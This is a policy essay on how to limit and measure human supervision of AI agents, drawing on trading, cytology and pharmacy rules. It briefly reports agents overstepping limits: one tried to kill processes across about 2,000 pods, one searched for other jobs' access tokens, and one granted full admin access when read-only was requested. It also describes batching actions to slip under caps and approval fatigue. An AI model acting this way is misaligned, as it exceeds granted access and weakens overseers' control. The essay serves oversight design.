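An agent can make many changes with one tool call. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal session in which Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of programs running on shared computers). An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran. A count of tool calls might have recorded the attempt as only a few actions.

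The refund shop could use the same technique to stay under a cap. If its agents saved up an hour's payments and sent them in one file, then did the same with the emails, 150 outward calls would become two, but customers would still receive 75 payments and 75 emails. A rule should therefore count effects (each payment made, each person contacted and each record changed) so that an operator gains nothing by batching.

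A single change can have effects that no count of actions measures. An agent that raised the shop's automatic refund limit from £50 to £500 would alter one record, but the new limit would apply to every later claim. In another of Anthropic's internal cases, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control. Granting either kind of access is one action. A rule could require a person to approve each such change, whatever the hourly total.

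### Searches and payments

A cap on tool calls per hour would reward a shop for checking less. Lookups make up five-sixths of the refund desk's tool calls. Under a cap of 900 calls an hour, the shop could double its payments by having the agents make four lookups per claim instead of ten. Each claim would then take six calls, so the agents could settle 150 claims an hour. If the shop instead kept all ten lookups and added four to recheck each decision, each claim would take 16 calls and the agents could settle only 56 claims an hour.

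Counting only outward actions removes this incentive, but it still counts a message the same as a payment. Asking a customer for a missing receipt would use up allowance that could have gone to a refund, so the shop would have a reason to let its agents guess. A cap on payments alone avoids that problem, but it leaves out messages that could mislead or offend a customer. It also ignores the size of each refund unless the rule weights each one by possible harm.

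Reads can also do harm. In one incident that Anthropic uses to illustrate its automatic check, an agent met a login error and began searching files for other access tokens, which might have belonged to a different job. An agent can also read private records it doesn't need to see. Restricting which files the agent can open would address these dangers more directly than limiting the number of reads, which would be a poor defence because one search may be enough to find a password.

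### Bursts

An average of 75 payments an hour could mean one every 48 seconds or all 75 in the first minute. Suppose a faulty update makes the agents pay every customer twice the right amount, and the supervisor takes ten minutes to notice. By then the agents have made 12 or 13 wrong payments if the payments are evenly spaced, or all 75 if they are made in the first minute.

A limit for each clock hour would not prevent this, and would even allow 75 payments at 9:59 and another 75 at 10:00. A rolling limit, which applies to any 60 minutes in a row, would stop the second burst but not the first. A shorter window, such as five payments in any four minutes, works better because it still allows 75 payments an hour but no more than 15 in ten minutes. The payment software could enforce the limit by holding back the sixth payment, and customers whose claims arrived together would wait a little longer.

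The right window depends on how quickly someone can notice a fault and stop the agents. It might be minutes for refunds, but even a second could be too long for an agent that deletes files, so the operator would need a control that takes effect before the deletion.

### Messages per second in trading law

European financial law already uses a count of automated actions. It defines high-frequency trading, a class of algorithmic trading, partly by a high rate of messages, which are orders, quotes and cancellations. Article 19 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2017) defines a high rate as an average of at least two messages a second in any single financial instrument on a trading venue, or at least four a second across all instruments on the venue. The UK kept the threshold of two in its own version, according to Better Regulation's *Article 19 High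 frequency algorithmic trading technique*.

*Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading* (2019), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, explains the calculation. The firm averages its messages in each instrument over that instrument's trading hours, then adds the averages for the second test. Only liquid instruments, those that trade readily, count. A firm sending 1.5 messages a second in each of three liquid shares is below the first threshold in every share, but its total of 4.5 is above the second.

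Two messages a second is 7,200 an hour, as many actions as the refund desk takes in a shift. The unit suits trading because an exchange receives every message and can keep its own record. But the test doesn't account for order size, so an order for a million shares counts the same as the cancellation of an order for ten. Averaging over the day also hides bursts. On a trading day of eight and a half hours, a firm could send 60,000 messages in one instrument within ten minutes, or 100 a second, and still average less than two a second for the day.

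A firm that crosses the threshold can face additional duties, such as keeping records of its orders in a set form for the authorities (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, 2017), but it does not have to slow down or hire more supervisors. A rule on agents could similarly require an operator to keep full logs and explain how it supervises its agents if they exceed a certain rate of outward actions. A badly chosen threshold would do less damage in such a rule than in a cap, because an operator over the threshold would face extra paperwork but could carry on working.

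### Decisions that reach the supervisor

The number of actions the agents take and the number of decisions the supervisor makes can move in opposite directions. The refund agents take 900 actions an hour, while the supervisor handles about 11 cases, counting escalations and spot checks. If the shop required approval for every payment, the supervisor would have 75 payments an hour to approve, even though the agents' work would not change. At two minutes each, the time a spot check takes, approving an hour's payments would take two and a half hours.

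A person in that position could keep up only by approving without much thought. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this as approval fatigue, in which users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. It is a position paper that draws on other people's research and reports no experiment of its own.

The available figures on approvals come mostly from Anthropic, whose Claude Code traditionally asked the user before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026 the company reported that users approved 97% of these requests; an earlier figure was 93%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the rate does not prove that people were careless. However, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. They may find a plan easier to judge than a single command, or have more opinions about how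 to do a job than about whether a command is dangerous.

Many users also choose to receive fewer approval requests. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that automatic approval becomes more common with experience. According to jc-aiwiki's summary, its use rises from about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% among those with 750 or more. The study attributes the rise to users gradually coming to trust the product, but notes that manual approval was the default, so some of the rise may come from users changing the settings to suit their preferences as they learn the product.

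Experienced users still supervise. They interrupted Claude in about 9% of work steps, compared with 5% for new users, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. A count of approval requests would show this change as a large fall in the supervisor's work, although watching for trouble also takes attention.

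Agents can have more autonomy on hard tasks than on easy ones. On Anthropic's public API, some form of human oversight accompanied 87% of tool calls on simple tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. A long task has too many steps for anyone to approve one by one, so people approve a smaller share of them, even though mistakes in such work are harder to spot.

### How well people check at high volume

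Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers for what they believed was a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

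The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot be the main reason for the failures, because five out of six testers missed the command even early on. A cap that kept every tester as alert as at the start would still have let most of the dangerous commands through. The drop also followed the number of requests since the session began, which an hourly limit does not control. Even at ten requests an hour, a supervisor would reach 50 by mid-afternoon. Breaks and task rotation, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend, might help more, though the experiment did not test them.

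The numbers warrant caution because the testers were working in a practice environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, and people protecting their own files might be more careful. Those who had answered 50 requests may also have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic also published the results to support its decision to make the automatic check the default on several plans from 14 August. Under that setting, most actions go ahead without a request to the user, so a cap on approval requests would hardly restrict the agents.

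Grouping related decisions might improve the checking. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes at once, so that the reviewer can judge them together. At the refund desk, ten claims for the same faulty kettle would be easier to judge on one screen than scattered through the day. A rule could encourage this by counting the group as one decision by the supervisor but ten payments by the agents. The shop would need a limit on group size, because otherwise it could have the supervisor approve the whole day's claims with one click.

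### Code review under a target

The best evidence on what happens to review when output grows comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which another developer normally reviews before it is merged into the main version. The researchers had the full history of 196,212 pull requests and the usage logs of the AI tools.

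Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after first using the tools, relative to coworkers whose use had not changed in the same months. They estimate a gain of about 1.5 times, most of it from accumulated use. Because the rollout was not random, they are more confident that AI increased output than they are in the size of the increase.

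The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with comments from human reviewers fell from about 39% to 21%.

The percentages understate the increase in unreviewed code because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, 11 had no human review. By the end there were 310, and about 99 of them (32%) had no human review, a ninefold increase. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful reading and to have handled the extra requests by approving them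 without comment, although a silent approval can also follow a careful reading.

He and colleagues cite two findings as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. But these measures miss security flaws, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. The changes in review are also trends at one company that was unusually keen on AI, with no comparison group.

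One comparison suggests that reviewers did more than approve AI-written code without checking it. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, those the company labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. Similarly, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than human ones. But *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI in open-source projects were closed without explicit review.

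Comments per pull request are a poor guide when pull requests change size. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so a reviewer with the same number of requests had more to read. Counting lines would have shown this growth, but lines are easy to pad and vary greatly in difficulty. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that output in leading open-source AI projects had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. The rates were by far the lowest for accounts that run fleets of automated agents.

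Suppose a rule had limited each reviewer at the company to the number of pull requests they handled in early 2025. The company could have complied by hiring reviewers, merging less code, or letting automated review take over, as it did with much of the extra work. A limit on decisions per person protects the decisions people still make, but the rule must also specify which agent actions may go ahead without a human decision.

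## Slide limits in cytology after machines began pre-screening

Since the early 1990s, US law has limited how many slides each screener in a cytology laboratory may review. These screeners, whom the law calls cytotechnologists, use a microscope to examine cells, mostly from Pap tests, which check for early signs of cervical cancer. A slide usually carries one patient's sample, which may contain tens of thousands of cells, only a few of them abnormal. When machines began to do part of the screening, regulators had to decide how much of each slide to count as reviewed by a person.

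### From 200 slides a day to 100

In November 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on several women who were harmed after laboratories missed abnormal cells in their Pap tests. *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices* (Birdsong, 2012) reports that each screener in some of these laboratories examined about 200 or more slides a day. A pathologist recalls in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) that some employers of the time paid screeners by the case or set quotas above 200.

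Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, and the regulations that followed limited each screener to 100 slides in 24 hours. Screeners must spread those 100 slides over at least eight hours, which gives them an average of at least 4.8 minutes a slide. Screeners who read 200 slides in eight hours had 2.4 minutes for each. Birdsong notes that regulators had no robust data for the 100-slide limit, though a limit was clearly needed. Gutierrez (2016) reports in *Cytology Workload Issues* that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, attributes the figure to expert consensus.

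### Fields of view

The FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System in 2003 and a competitor, the FocalPoint GS, in 2008. In both semi-automated systems, a machine scans the slide and picks out fields of view, small areas that seem most likely to contain abnormal cells. *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload* (Gagnon, 2012) lists 22 fields per slide for ThinPrep and ten for FocalPoint. The screener looks only at those fields and reports the slide as negative if they are all normal. The screener manually reviews the full slide if any field looks abnormal, the sample may be inadequate, or the machine finds no fields.

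Like a supervisor who reads an agent's summary of its own work, the screener judges the whole from parts that a machine selected. Yet screeners missed abnormal cells mainly because they failed to recognise them, not because the machine left them out. Elsheikh reports in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force* that in most of the missed cases, at least one of the selected fields contained abnormal cells.

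Because the new method was faster, the product labels set higher limits of 200 slides a day for ThinPrep and 170 for FocalPoint. Both limits came from the makers' trials. *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices* (Faison, 2012) explains that the makers recorded each screener's slides and hours, leaving out days of less than four hours and any data from screeners whose accuracy had dropped. They then took an hourly rate near the top of the range and multiplied it by eight, with no allowance for breaks.

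Elsheikh objects that no screener in either trial kept up such rates for a full day. The fastest ThinPrep screener, who read 230 slides a day, averaged only 4.2 hours of screening. At the laboratory where screeners worked 7.8 hours, the average was 109 slides.

### The 2010 formula

The labels gave a daily total but no rule for counting a slide that had both kinds of review. A laboratory could argue for counting it as half a slide, because it had gone through the machine, or as a whole slide, because a person had examined all of it. Paxton reports that government inspectors counted these slides one way and inspectors from the College of American Pathologists another.

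Faison shows why the ThinPrep limit of 200 slides a day could not apply to every laboratory. In the trial, 22% of slides needed a full review. In a laboratory where half did, a screener who examined 200 slides would do 100 full reviews, which is already the legal limit for a day, and would also have to look at the fields on the other 100 slides.

The FDA worked out the time for each kind of review from the trial itself. If a full review takes 4.8 minutes and *f* is the time for the fields of view, then 200 slides with 44 full reviews fill a day of 480 minutes:

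200 × *f* + 44 × 4.8 = 480

This makes *f* about 1.35 minutes, and a slide with both reviews takes 6.15 minutes. Dividing these times by 4.8 gives 0.28 and 1.28 slides. The FocalPoint trial, with 170 slides and 31% full reviews, gives the same weights. Faison regards this as some confirmation, but it is fairly weak because both calculations assume the 4.8 minutes and both limits came from the same kind of extrapolation.

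The agency thought these weights too awkward for daily use, so in July 2010 it published rounder and stricter ones:

slides counted = 0.5 × (fields of view only) + 1 × (full review only) + 1.5 × (both)

The total may not exceed 100. Suppose a screener examines 100 slides, of which 80 need only the field-of-view review and 20 need both reviews. These slides count as 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 1.5, or 70. With the same mix, the screener could examine about 143 slides (100 ÷ 0.7) before reaching the limit.

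| Slides that need a full review as well | Original ThinPrep label | Weights from the trial | 2010 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 357 | 200 |
| 22%, as in the trial | 200 | 200 | 139 |
| 50% | 200 | 128 | 100 |

The limit therefore adjusts to the mix of work, which a plain count of slides or agents cannot do. The total would also be the same whether the laboratory used two small scanners or one large one, because the formula counts only what the person examines.

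However, under this formula, a screener who sees something odd in a field and examines the whole slide uses up another full slide of the day's allowance. Some people in the profession told Paxton that such a slide should count as one, because the screener already has an impression of it. But the second review takes time, and a lower weight would understate it. The main difficulty is that screeners themselves decide when to review the whole slide. If they did full reviews on 5% of slides instead of 20%, they could examine 182 slides a day instead of 143.

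In 2011, the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that screeners fully review at least 15% of machine-screened slides, or twice the share in which the laboratory finds abnormal cells, whichever is greater. A refund desk could similarly require its supervisor to open at least a set share of claims every day. The shop would then gain less by setting its agents to escalate fewer claims.

### Whether the weights are right

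The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later timed 102 screeners on three systems, the third being a modified version of ThinPrep. Gutierrez reports that the median time for a full review was close to the 4.8 minutes implied by the limit of 100 slides. If regulators had used the 75th percentile, a time that only a quarter of reviews exceeded, they might have had to lower the limit. But a timing study doesn't measure how long screeners need to find disease.

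In each of two small experiments on accuracy, three screeners worked at their usual pace, then as fast as they could without losing quality, and finally 15% faster than that. On ThinPrep, the average rose from 87 slides a day to 118 over eight weeks, and the share of slides the screeners called abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%. On FocalPoint, the average rose from 77 to 114 over six weeks, the share called abnormal fell from 15.5% to 10.5%, and the share given a full review fell from 38% to 19%.

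The FocalPoint screeners would have stayed well within the 2010 limit throughout. Under the formula, their usual day counts as about 67 slides. Their fastest day, when they missed more, counts as about 79, which leaves a fifth of their allowance unused. The actual number of slides grew by almost half between the two, but the formula's count grew by only a sixth because the screeners did fewer full reviews.

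Six people are too few to base a national limit on, and the experiments had no group that kept to its usual pace. Screeners might also have adapted with more time or with feedback on their mistakes. But the two laboratories used different machines and got similar results. Elsheikh also cites a 2010 comparison by Renshaw, which found that the machine helped screeners detect more serious abnormalities at 60 to 103 slides a day but not above 103.

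Based partly on this evidence, the American Society of Cytopathology advised laboratories to average no more than 70 slides a day by the FDA's count. That would permit 140 slides if none needed a full review, or 100 with the mix in the worked example. Elsheikh explains in CAP Today that the figure is an average across a laboratory's screeners, not a maximum for each one. He chaired the society's task force and took part in both experiments, so the advice and the evidence are not independent. The other main professional societies nonetheless endorsed the advice.

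The task force also calculated how little of a screener's day is spent looking at cells. At 200 slides in eight hours, each slide gets 144 seconds. Handling the slide takes 48 of them, and checking the patient's details and entering the result take another 43. That leaves 53 seconds to examine 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds each. The trials had left out most of the computer work. An employer who timed only a supervisor's decision on a refund would make the same mistake, because the supervisor also has to open the claim, read its history and record the outcome.

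Laboratories cannot easily tell from their own records whether the limit is too high. Federal rules make them re-examine at least 10% of negative slides, but Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, points out that the second look has the same weaknesses as the first. For example, a laboratory might have 100 abnormal slides and recheck every one that the first screener calls negative. If the screener finds 90 and the checker finds half of the other ten, the laboratory will estimate that the first screening misses about 5%. It will get the same estimate if the screener finds only 70 and the checker finds an eighth of the other 30.

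In 2016 Gutierrez proposed giving each screener personal weights instead. The imaging system would start each person at the median times from the CDC study, then update the weights from that person's work over the previous two to four weeks, within a fixed range. This would suit a workforce whose speeds differ widely. It would also reward haste, since a screener who cut a full review from 4.8 minutes to 3.6 would see the weight of a full review fall to 0.75 and could then do 133 a day. The fixed range would limit this effect but not remove it, and the system would also need a measure of accuracy.

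### How AI-assisted systems count

The newest machines show the screener pictures instead of moving a microscope. Hologic, the maker of ThinPrep, sells a system called Genius that photographs the whole slide and uses a neural network to select cells. The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* describes a gallery of five rows of six images, and the screener can request six more for each row. The screener must look at the entire gallery and, if still uncertain, examine the glass slide.

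The weights have not changed. Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), the US instructions for use, gives an AI-assisted review the same weight as a review of the fields of view, so a screener may review up to 200 cases a day. In one of its examples, 180 cases reviewed only on screen and six reviewed both on screen and on the glass slide count as 99 slides.

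In Hologic's clinical study, screeners using Genius correctly flagged 81.5% of cases with serious precancerous changes or cancer, compared with 74.0% by hand, but they also raised more false alarms. At one of the four laboratories, detection of abnormal cells in general fell from 93.2% by hand to 87.7% with Genius.

Hologic also compared the speed and accuracy of the 12 screeners. Their median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds a case, and the slower ones were no more accurate. The company concluded that review time had not affected performance. But this compares different people, some of whom may be both fast and accurate. Setting a workload limit requires knowing what happens when the same person speeds up, which the earlier experiments tested.

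Other studies suggest that the amount of work counted as half a slide now varies widely. In *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, a review took 70 seconds on Genius and 138 seconds on the older ThinPrep system. Each review counts as half a slide on either system, so a limit of 100 slides allows 200 reviews, which would take just under four hours on Genius and seven hours and 40 minutes on ThinPrep.

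In *Validation of AI-assisted ThinPrep Pap test screening*, screeners were slower with both methods, averaging 3.8 minutes on screen and 7.1 by hand. That ratio of 0.54 suggests the weight of 0.5 is about right. But the ceiling looks too high, because 200 on-screen reviews at that pace would take more than 12 hours. A limit can therefore weight tasks correctly relative to one another and still allow more work than fits in a working day.

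Laboratories may next stop showing some slides to human screeners. *AI-assisted system improves the work efficiency of cytologists via excluding cytology-negative slides* found that an AI system classed nearly 70% of slides as negative. Human screeners agreed on 98.3% of these 29,625 slides and found mostly mild abnormalities in the other 510 or so. If a laboratory trusted the AI, nobody would look at the slides it classed as negative, and the present formula would count them as zero. Similarly, 513 claims a shift already go through the refund desk unseen.

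### How the numbers change

The regulation has hardly changed since laboratories began using screening machines. It requires them to follow the manufacturer's instructions, so the weight for each new machine comes from a label that the FDA has reviewed, and the rule can cover new technology without a new law. A regulator could similarly have each AI vendor state how much supervision its agents need, but the vendor would supply the evidence and would profit from a low figure. The ThinPrep label was in use for seven years before the FDA corrected the count.

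An approved label also describes a fixed product. The FDA's evaluation specifies that the Genius algorithm stays locked and does not keep learning from the slides it processes. Agents change when their vendors update them, so an agent's weight would need an expiry date or a new measurement after each update.

States may set stricter limits than the federal one, and New York has long allowed only 80 gynaecological slides a day. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026), a set of revisions proposed in August, appears to raise this to 100. It would also delete a standard that lets a laboratory's director approve up to 96 for an accurate and experienced screener. State law requires New York's limit to be at least as strict as the federal one, so it could not exceed 100.

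The proposal would therefore move New York away from the professional societies' advice. A screener who spends six and a half hours a day on gynaecological slides may examine 65 now and could examine 81 under the new limit. New York would still require laboratories to assess the performance of people new to a machine every three months during the first year, instead of every six.

### A limit that follows the person

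Federal regulations bar anyone from examining more than 100 slides in 24 hours, "irrespective of the site or laboratory" (eCFR, the government's online edition). Screeners must also record the slides they examine for any other employer and the hours they spend, according to FindLaw's *Standard; Cytotechnologist responsibilities* (2025).

New York goes further in its statute, published in New York State Senate's *Clinical laboratories and cytotechnologists examining Pap smears* (2024). A screener with several employers must tell each laboratory how much work he or she has already done that day. Laboratories may not require, encourage or permit anyone to exceed the limit. A screener who breaks the rule faces a penalty of up to $500.

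The rule relies on the screener's honesty, because the second laboratory cannot see the first one's records and the screener may want the extra pay. A screener works at one microscope at a time, so adding up the day's slides is enough. The problem is harder for agents, because a supervisor shared by several companies could watch all their agents at once. Each company would need to know about the supervisor's work for the others while it was going on. If every agent's log identified its supervisor, an inspector could at least combine the records afterwards.

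The limit also shrinks with the hours worked:

maximum slides = hours spent examining slides × 100 ÷ 8

The limit depends on hours worked, so someone who screens for four hours may examine at most 50 slides. Robert Bredt, who inspects laboratories, told Paxton that a laboratory that handled only one slide a year could in theory break the rule by screening it in four minutes. He had never known a laboratory to notice on its own that a screener had exceeded the limit. The laboratories' forms recorded the daily total but did not relate it to the hours worked, so he found the breaches with a calculator. Software could do the same calculation automatically from logs of agents' work, if the logs recorded when the supervisor was actually on duty.

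A laboratory that breaches the limit must have every slide from that day screened again, which is expensive. The equivalent at the refund desk would be to recheck the day's claims whenever the supervisor had exceeded the cap. That might deter an employer more than a small fine, and it would find some of the errors.

The regulation also makes the limit an absolute maximum and forbids laboratories from using it as a performance target. Supervisors must set a personal limit for each screener, based on accuracy, and reassess it every six months. Even so, Bredt estimated that laboratories set the limit at the maximum for 95% to 99% of their screeners. Paxton reports unconfirmed rumours that, once the first machine was in place, some owners told staff to finish 200 slides before going home. Forbidding quotas would probably not be enough to keep a cap on agents from becoming a target either.

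### Where slides and agents differ

Slides come in a standard form, though a pathologist complained to Paxton that the rule treats thyroid samples and Pap tests as the same work. Agents' tasks vary far more in length and in how much harm a mistake would do, so three weights that suit a cytology laboratory could not cover a company whose agents answer emails, write code and move money.

Missing a cancer on one slide also does not affect the results of the other 99 patients. Agents, however, pass work to one another, so several may build on an error that the supervisor missed in one agent's output. Checking 20 connected agents could therefore take much more than 20 times as long as checking one, and a formula that adds up separate items would underestimate that time.

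The greatest difference between slides and agents is that an agent can go on making payments or sending messages after its supervisor has run out of time. A laboratory that reaches its limit on Friday afternoon can leave the remaining slides until Monday, and although the delay may matter to a patient, the cells will not have changed. A limit on how much a supervisor reviews would protect the quality of each review, but the employer would also have to stop the agents from acting on anything still in the queue.

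## Technicians checking technicians and agents checking agents

An employer could have another agent do some of the checking so that the agents don't stop whenever the supervisor runs out of time. American pharmacies have used a similar arrangement, called tech-check-tech, for decades. A trained technician makes the final check of an order that another technician has filled, and the pharmacist no longer inspects every order. This frees much of the pharmacist's time, which raises the question of whether the pharmacist may then supervise more technicians.

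### What the pharmacy ratio assumed

Pharmacy technicians take drugs from the shelf, count or pour them, fill the container and attach the label. The number of technicians one pharmacist may supervise varies by US state. The National Association of Chain Drug Stores' table *Pharmacy Technician Requirements Across the States* (2022) lists limits of three in Alabama and Arkansas and six in Colorado.

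State laws have also traditionally required a pharmacist to make the final check of each filled prescription, as Andreski, Martin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Advancing Community Pharmacy Practice*. When both rules apply, limiting the number of technicians indirectly limits how much checking the pharmacist has to do, because the pharmacist must inspect every order the technicians fill.

Suppose each technician fills 100 prescriptions a day. For each one, the pharmacist spends half a minute checking the filled product and an average of one minute on clinical review and advice to the patient. Three technicians filling prescriptions give the pharmacist 450 minutes of work a day. If one becomes a checker, the other two fill 200 prescriptions, and the pharmacist spends 200 minutes on review and advice and five minutes auditing ten of the checks. Adding a fourth technician to fill prescriptions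 would bring output back to 300 a day.

| | Three technicians fill | Two fill, one checks | Three fill, one checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions a day | 300 | 200 | 300 |
| Products the pharmacist checks | 300 | 10 | 15 |
| Pharmacist's minutes a day | 450 | 205 | 308 |

When one of three technicians takes over the checking, the pharmacist's work falls by more than half, but the ratio of technicians to pharmacists stays at three to one. The cap now mainly limits how many prescriptions the pharmacy fills, and therefore how many clinical reviews the pharmacist does. The pharmacy also has to give up a filling technician to have a checker, just as a cap on the number of agents discourages using some of them as reviewers.

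A legislature could respond by allowing a fourth technician. But if it allowed enough technicians to fill the pharmacist's day again, the pharmacist would have no extra time for patients, and providing that time is the usual reason for adopting tech-check-tech.

### Which check moves

Only the product check moves to the technician, who compares the filled container with the prescription to catch a wrong drug, dose, form or quantity. The pharmacist still decides whether the prescription is right for the patient, checks the data that staff entered, and advises the patient. A technician could therefore correctly approve a bottle of the tablets the doctor ordered, and the pharmacist could still stop the order because the tablets react badly with another drug the patient takes.

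Wisconsin tested letting technicians check other technicians' work in community pharmacies from 2016 to 2019. A checking technician needed six months with the employer and either 2,000 hours of experience or an accredited course. After classroom and practical training, the technician had to check 1,000 prescriptions with at least 99.8% accuracy while a pharmacist rechecked every one. Nobody could check a prescription they had filled themselves.

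Once a technician qualified, a pharmacist rechecked at least 5% of that technician's work every day, and another technician could not do this audit. The pharmacist still had to check some prescriptions, including those mixed by staff, those for delivery, and any for which someone had overridden the software. Each pharmacy also had to declare that it would use the time saved for patient care and did not intend to cut staff.

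Andreski and colleagues report that qualifying one technician under these conditions took weeks or months in small pharmacies. When a qualified technician left, the pharmacist had to go back to checking everything, and a replacement technician was hard to find.

### How accurate the technicians are

Most of the research comes from hospitals, where technicians fill trays with single doses for each patient. In *Evaluating the accuracy of technicians and pharmacists in checking unit dose medication cassettes*, Ambrose, Saya and colleagues (2002) first tested 29 pharmacists, then trained 41 technicians and pharmacy interns, of whom 39 qualified. The pharmacists were 99.52% accurate and the qualified technicians 99.89%. A 2011 review by Alex Adams, Martin and Stolpe also found the two groups comparable. Koehler and Brown (2017) report in *Documenting the evolution of the relationship between the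 pharmacy support workforce* that some studies also measured how much time pharmacists gained for clinical work.

The Wisconsin pilot made this comparison in community pharmacies. Auditors found errors in 0.16% of 12,891 prescriptions that pharmacists had checked (about 21 errors), and later in 0.01% of 27,447 that technicians had checked (about three). When Andreski and colleagues gave each pharmacy equal weight, the average error rates were 0.19% and 0.03%, a statistically significant difference.

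The technicians probably checked well, but the study can't show that they check better than pharmacists. It compared the same pharmacies before and after the change, with no control group, so a general improvement during the year would have made the technicians look better. Every technician had also passed a test requiring 99.8% accuracy, while the pharmacists, whose average accuracy of 99.81% was just above that threshold, took no such test.

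The two groups may also have worked under different conditions. The rules kept some awkward prescriptions away from technicians, but the description of the baseline includes no such exclusion. At first, pharmacists, interns or technicians could do the second check, but later only pharmacists could. A pharmacist who checks between phone calls and patients' questions might also miss errors that a technician assigned only to checking would catch.

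The result may not apply widely, because the organisers chose pharmacies with an exemplary record in patient services. Sixteen joined, and 13 supplied data they had collected themselves. NACDS, whose members employ both pharmacists and technicians, helped pay for the study. Adams, the lead reviewer in 2011, has worked for NACDS as director of pharmacy programs, according to the authors' note in Adams and Stolpe's *Team Based Care*.

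An earlier trial in seven Iowa pharmacies was less favorable to technicians. The Iowa Pharmacy Association's *A Pharmacy Pilot or Demonstration Research Project for a New Practice Model* presents the trial as a way to involve pharmacists more in clinical services. Andreski and colleagues report an overall error rate of 0.27% for pharmacists and 0.51% for technicians. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few pharmacies it could easily have been real. Most of it came from administrative errors. The rates of errors that affected patient safety were close, at 0.053% for pharmacists and 0.065% for technicians.

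The time savings look large but are based on little data. In Iowa, the share of pharmacists' time spent on dispensing fell from 67% to 49%. In Wisconsin, it fell from 62% to 14% at the only pharmacy that kept consistent records.

### Accuracy and errors caught

A checker's accuracy can be misleading because most orders are correct before anyone checks them. At Spencer Hospital, technicians filled between 99.95% and 99.98% of items correctly. A checker who approved everything without looking would have been at least 99.95% accurate, above the 99.8% that Wisconsin required.

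The share of errors that a checker catches is a better measure. In the hospital's December 2012 figures, about 0.021% of items were wrong after filling and 0.001% after checking, which suggests that the checkers caught about 95% of errors. Only five errors that the checkers missed were discovered in 12 months, four of them by staff restocking the dispensing cabinets. These figures exclude errors that nobody found.

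Researchers can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors. Pharmacy Times (2003) reports that people found 93% to 97% of planted errors in independent double checks. But Wilson (2002), in *Review of Tech-Check-Tech*, found that only two of ten studies gave a catch rate, at 97% for technicians and 94% for pharmacists. Wilson concluded that there was no evidence against technicians checking single-dose trays, which is a weaker finding than proof that the practice is safe.

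### How ratios moved

States set their technician-to-pharmacist ratios separately from their rules on who may check a technician's work. In 2022 NACDS listed no ratio for Alaska, although technicians there could not make the final check. Colorado allowed six technicians per pharmacist but let a second technician do the pharmacist's check only in narrow cases, such as refilling a dispensing machine. Arizona also had no ratio, but it limited the number of people in a pharmacy by floor area.

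California used to let a lone pharmacist supervise one technician and each additional pharmacist supervise two. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1503* (2025) raised the maximum to three technicians per pharmacist from January 2026, so a pharmacy with two pharmacists on duty can now have six technicians instead of three. Clerical staff do not count toward the limit. When a pharmacist works alone, only one technician at a time may give vaccines, collect samples for tests or handle prescription transfers.

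Nothing in the record shows that technician checking led to this change. The new maximum doesn't cover technicians who fill prescriptions for hospital inpatients, the setting of most of the research. The Legislature's summary of the bill and the California State Board of Pharmacy's newsletter, *The Script* (2026), both report the higher number without giving a reason.

The usual argument for delegating more is that pharmacists' time is scarce. Adams and Stolpe argue that every minute a pharmacist spends on dispensing work that needs no judgement is a minute taken from patients. Burke (2020), who works for a body that certifies technicians, argues in *Embracing the Evolution of Pharmacy Practice by Empowering Pharmacy Technicians* that regulations have not kept up with what technicians can do.

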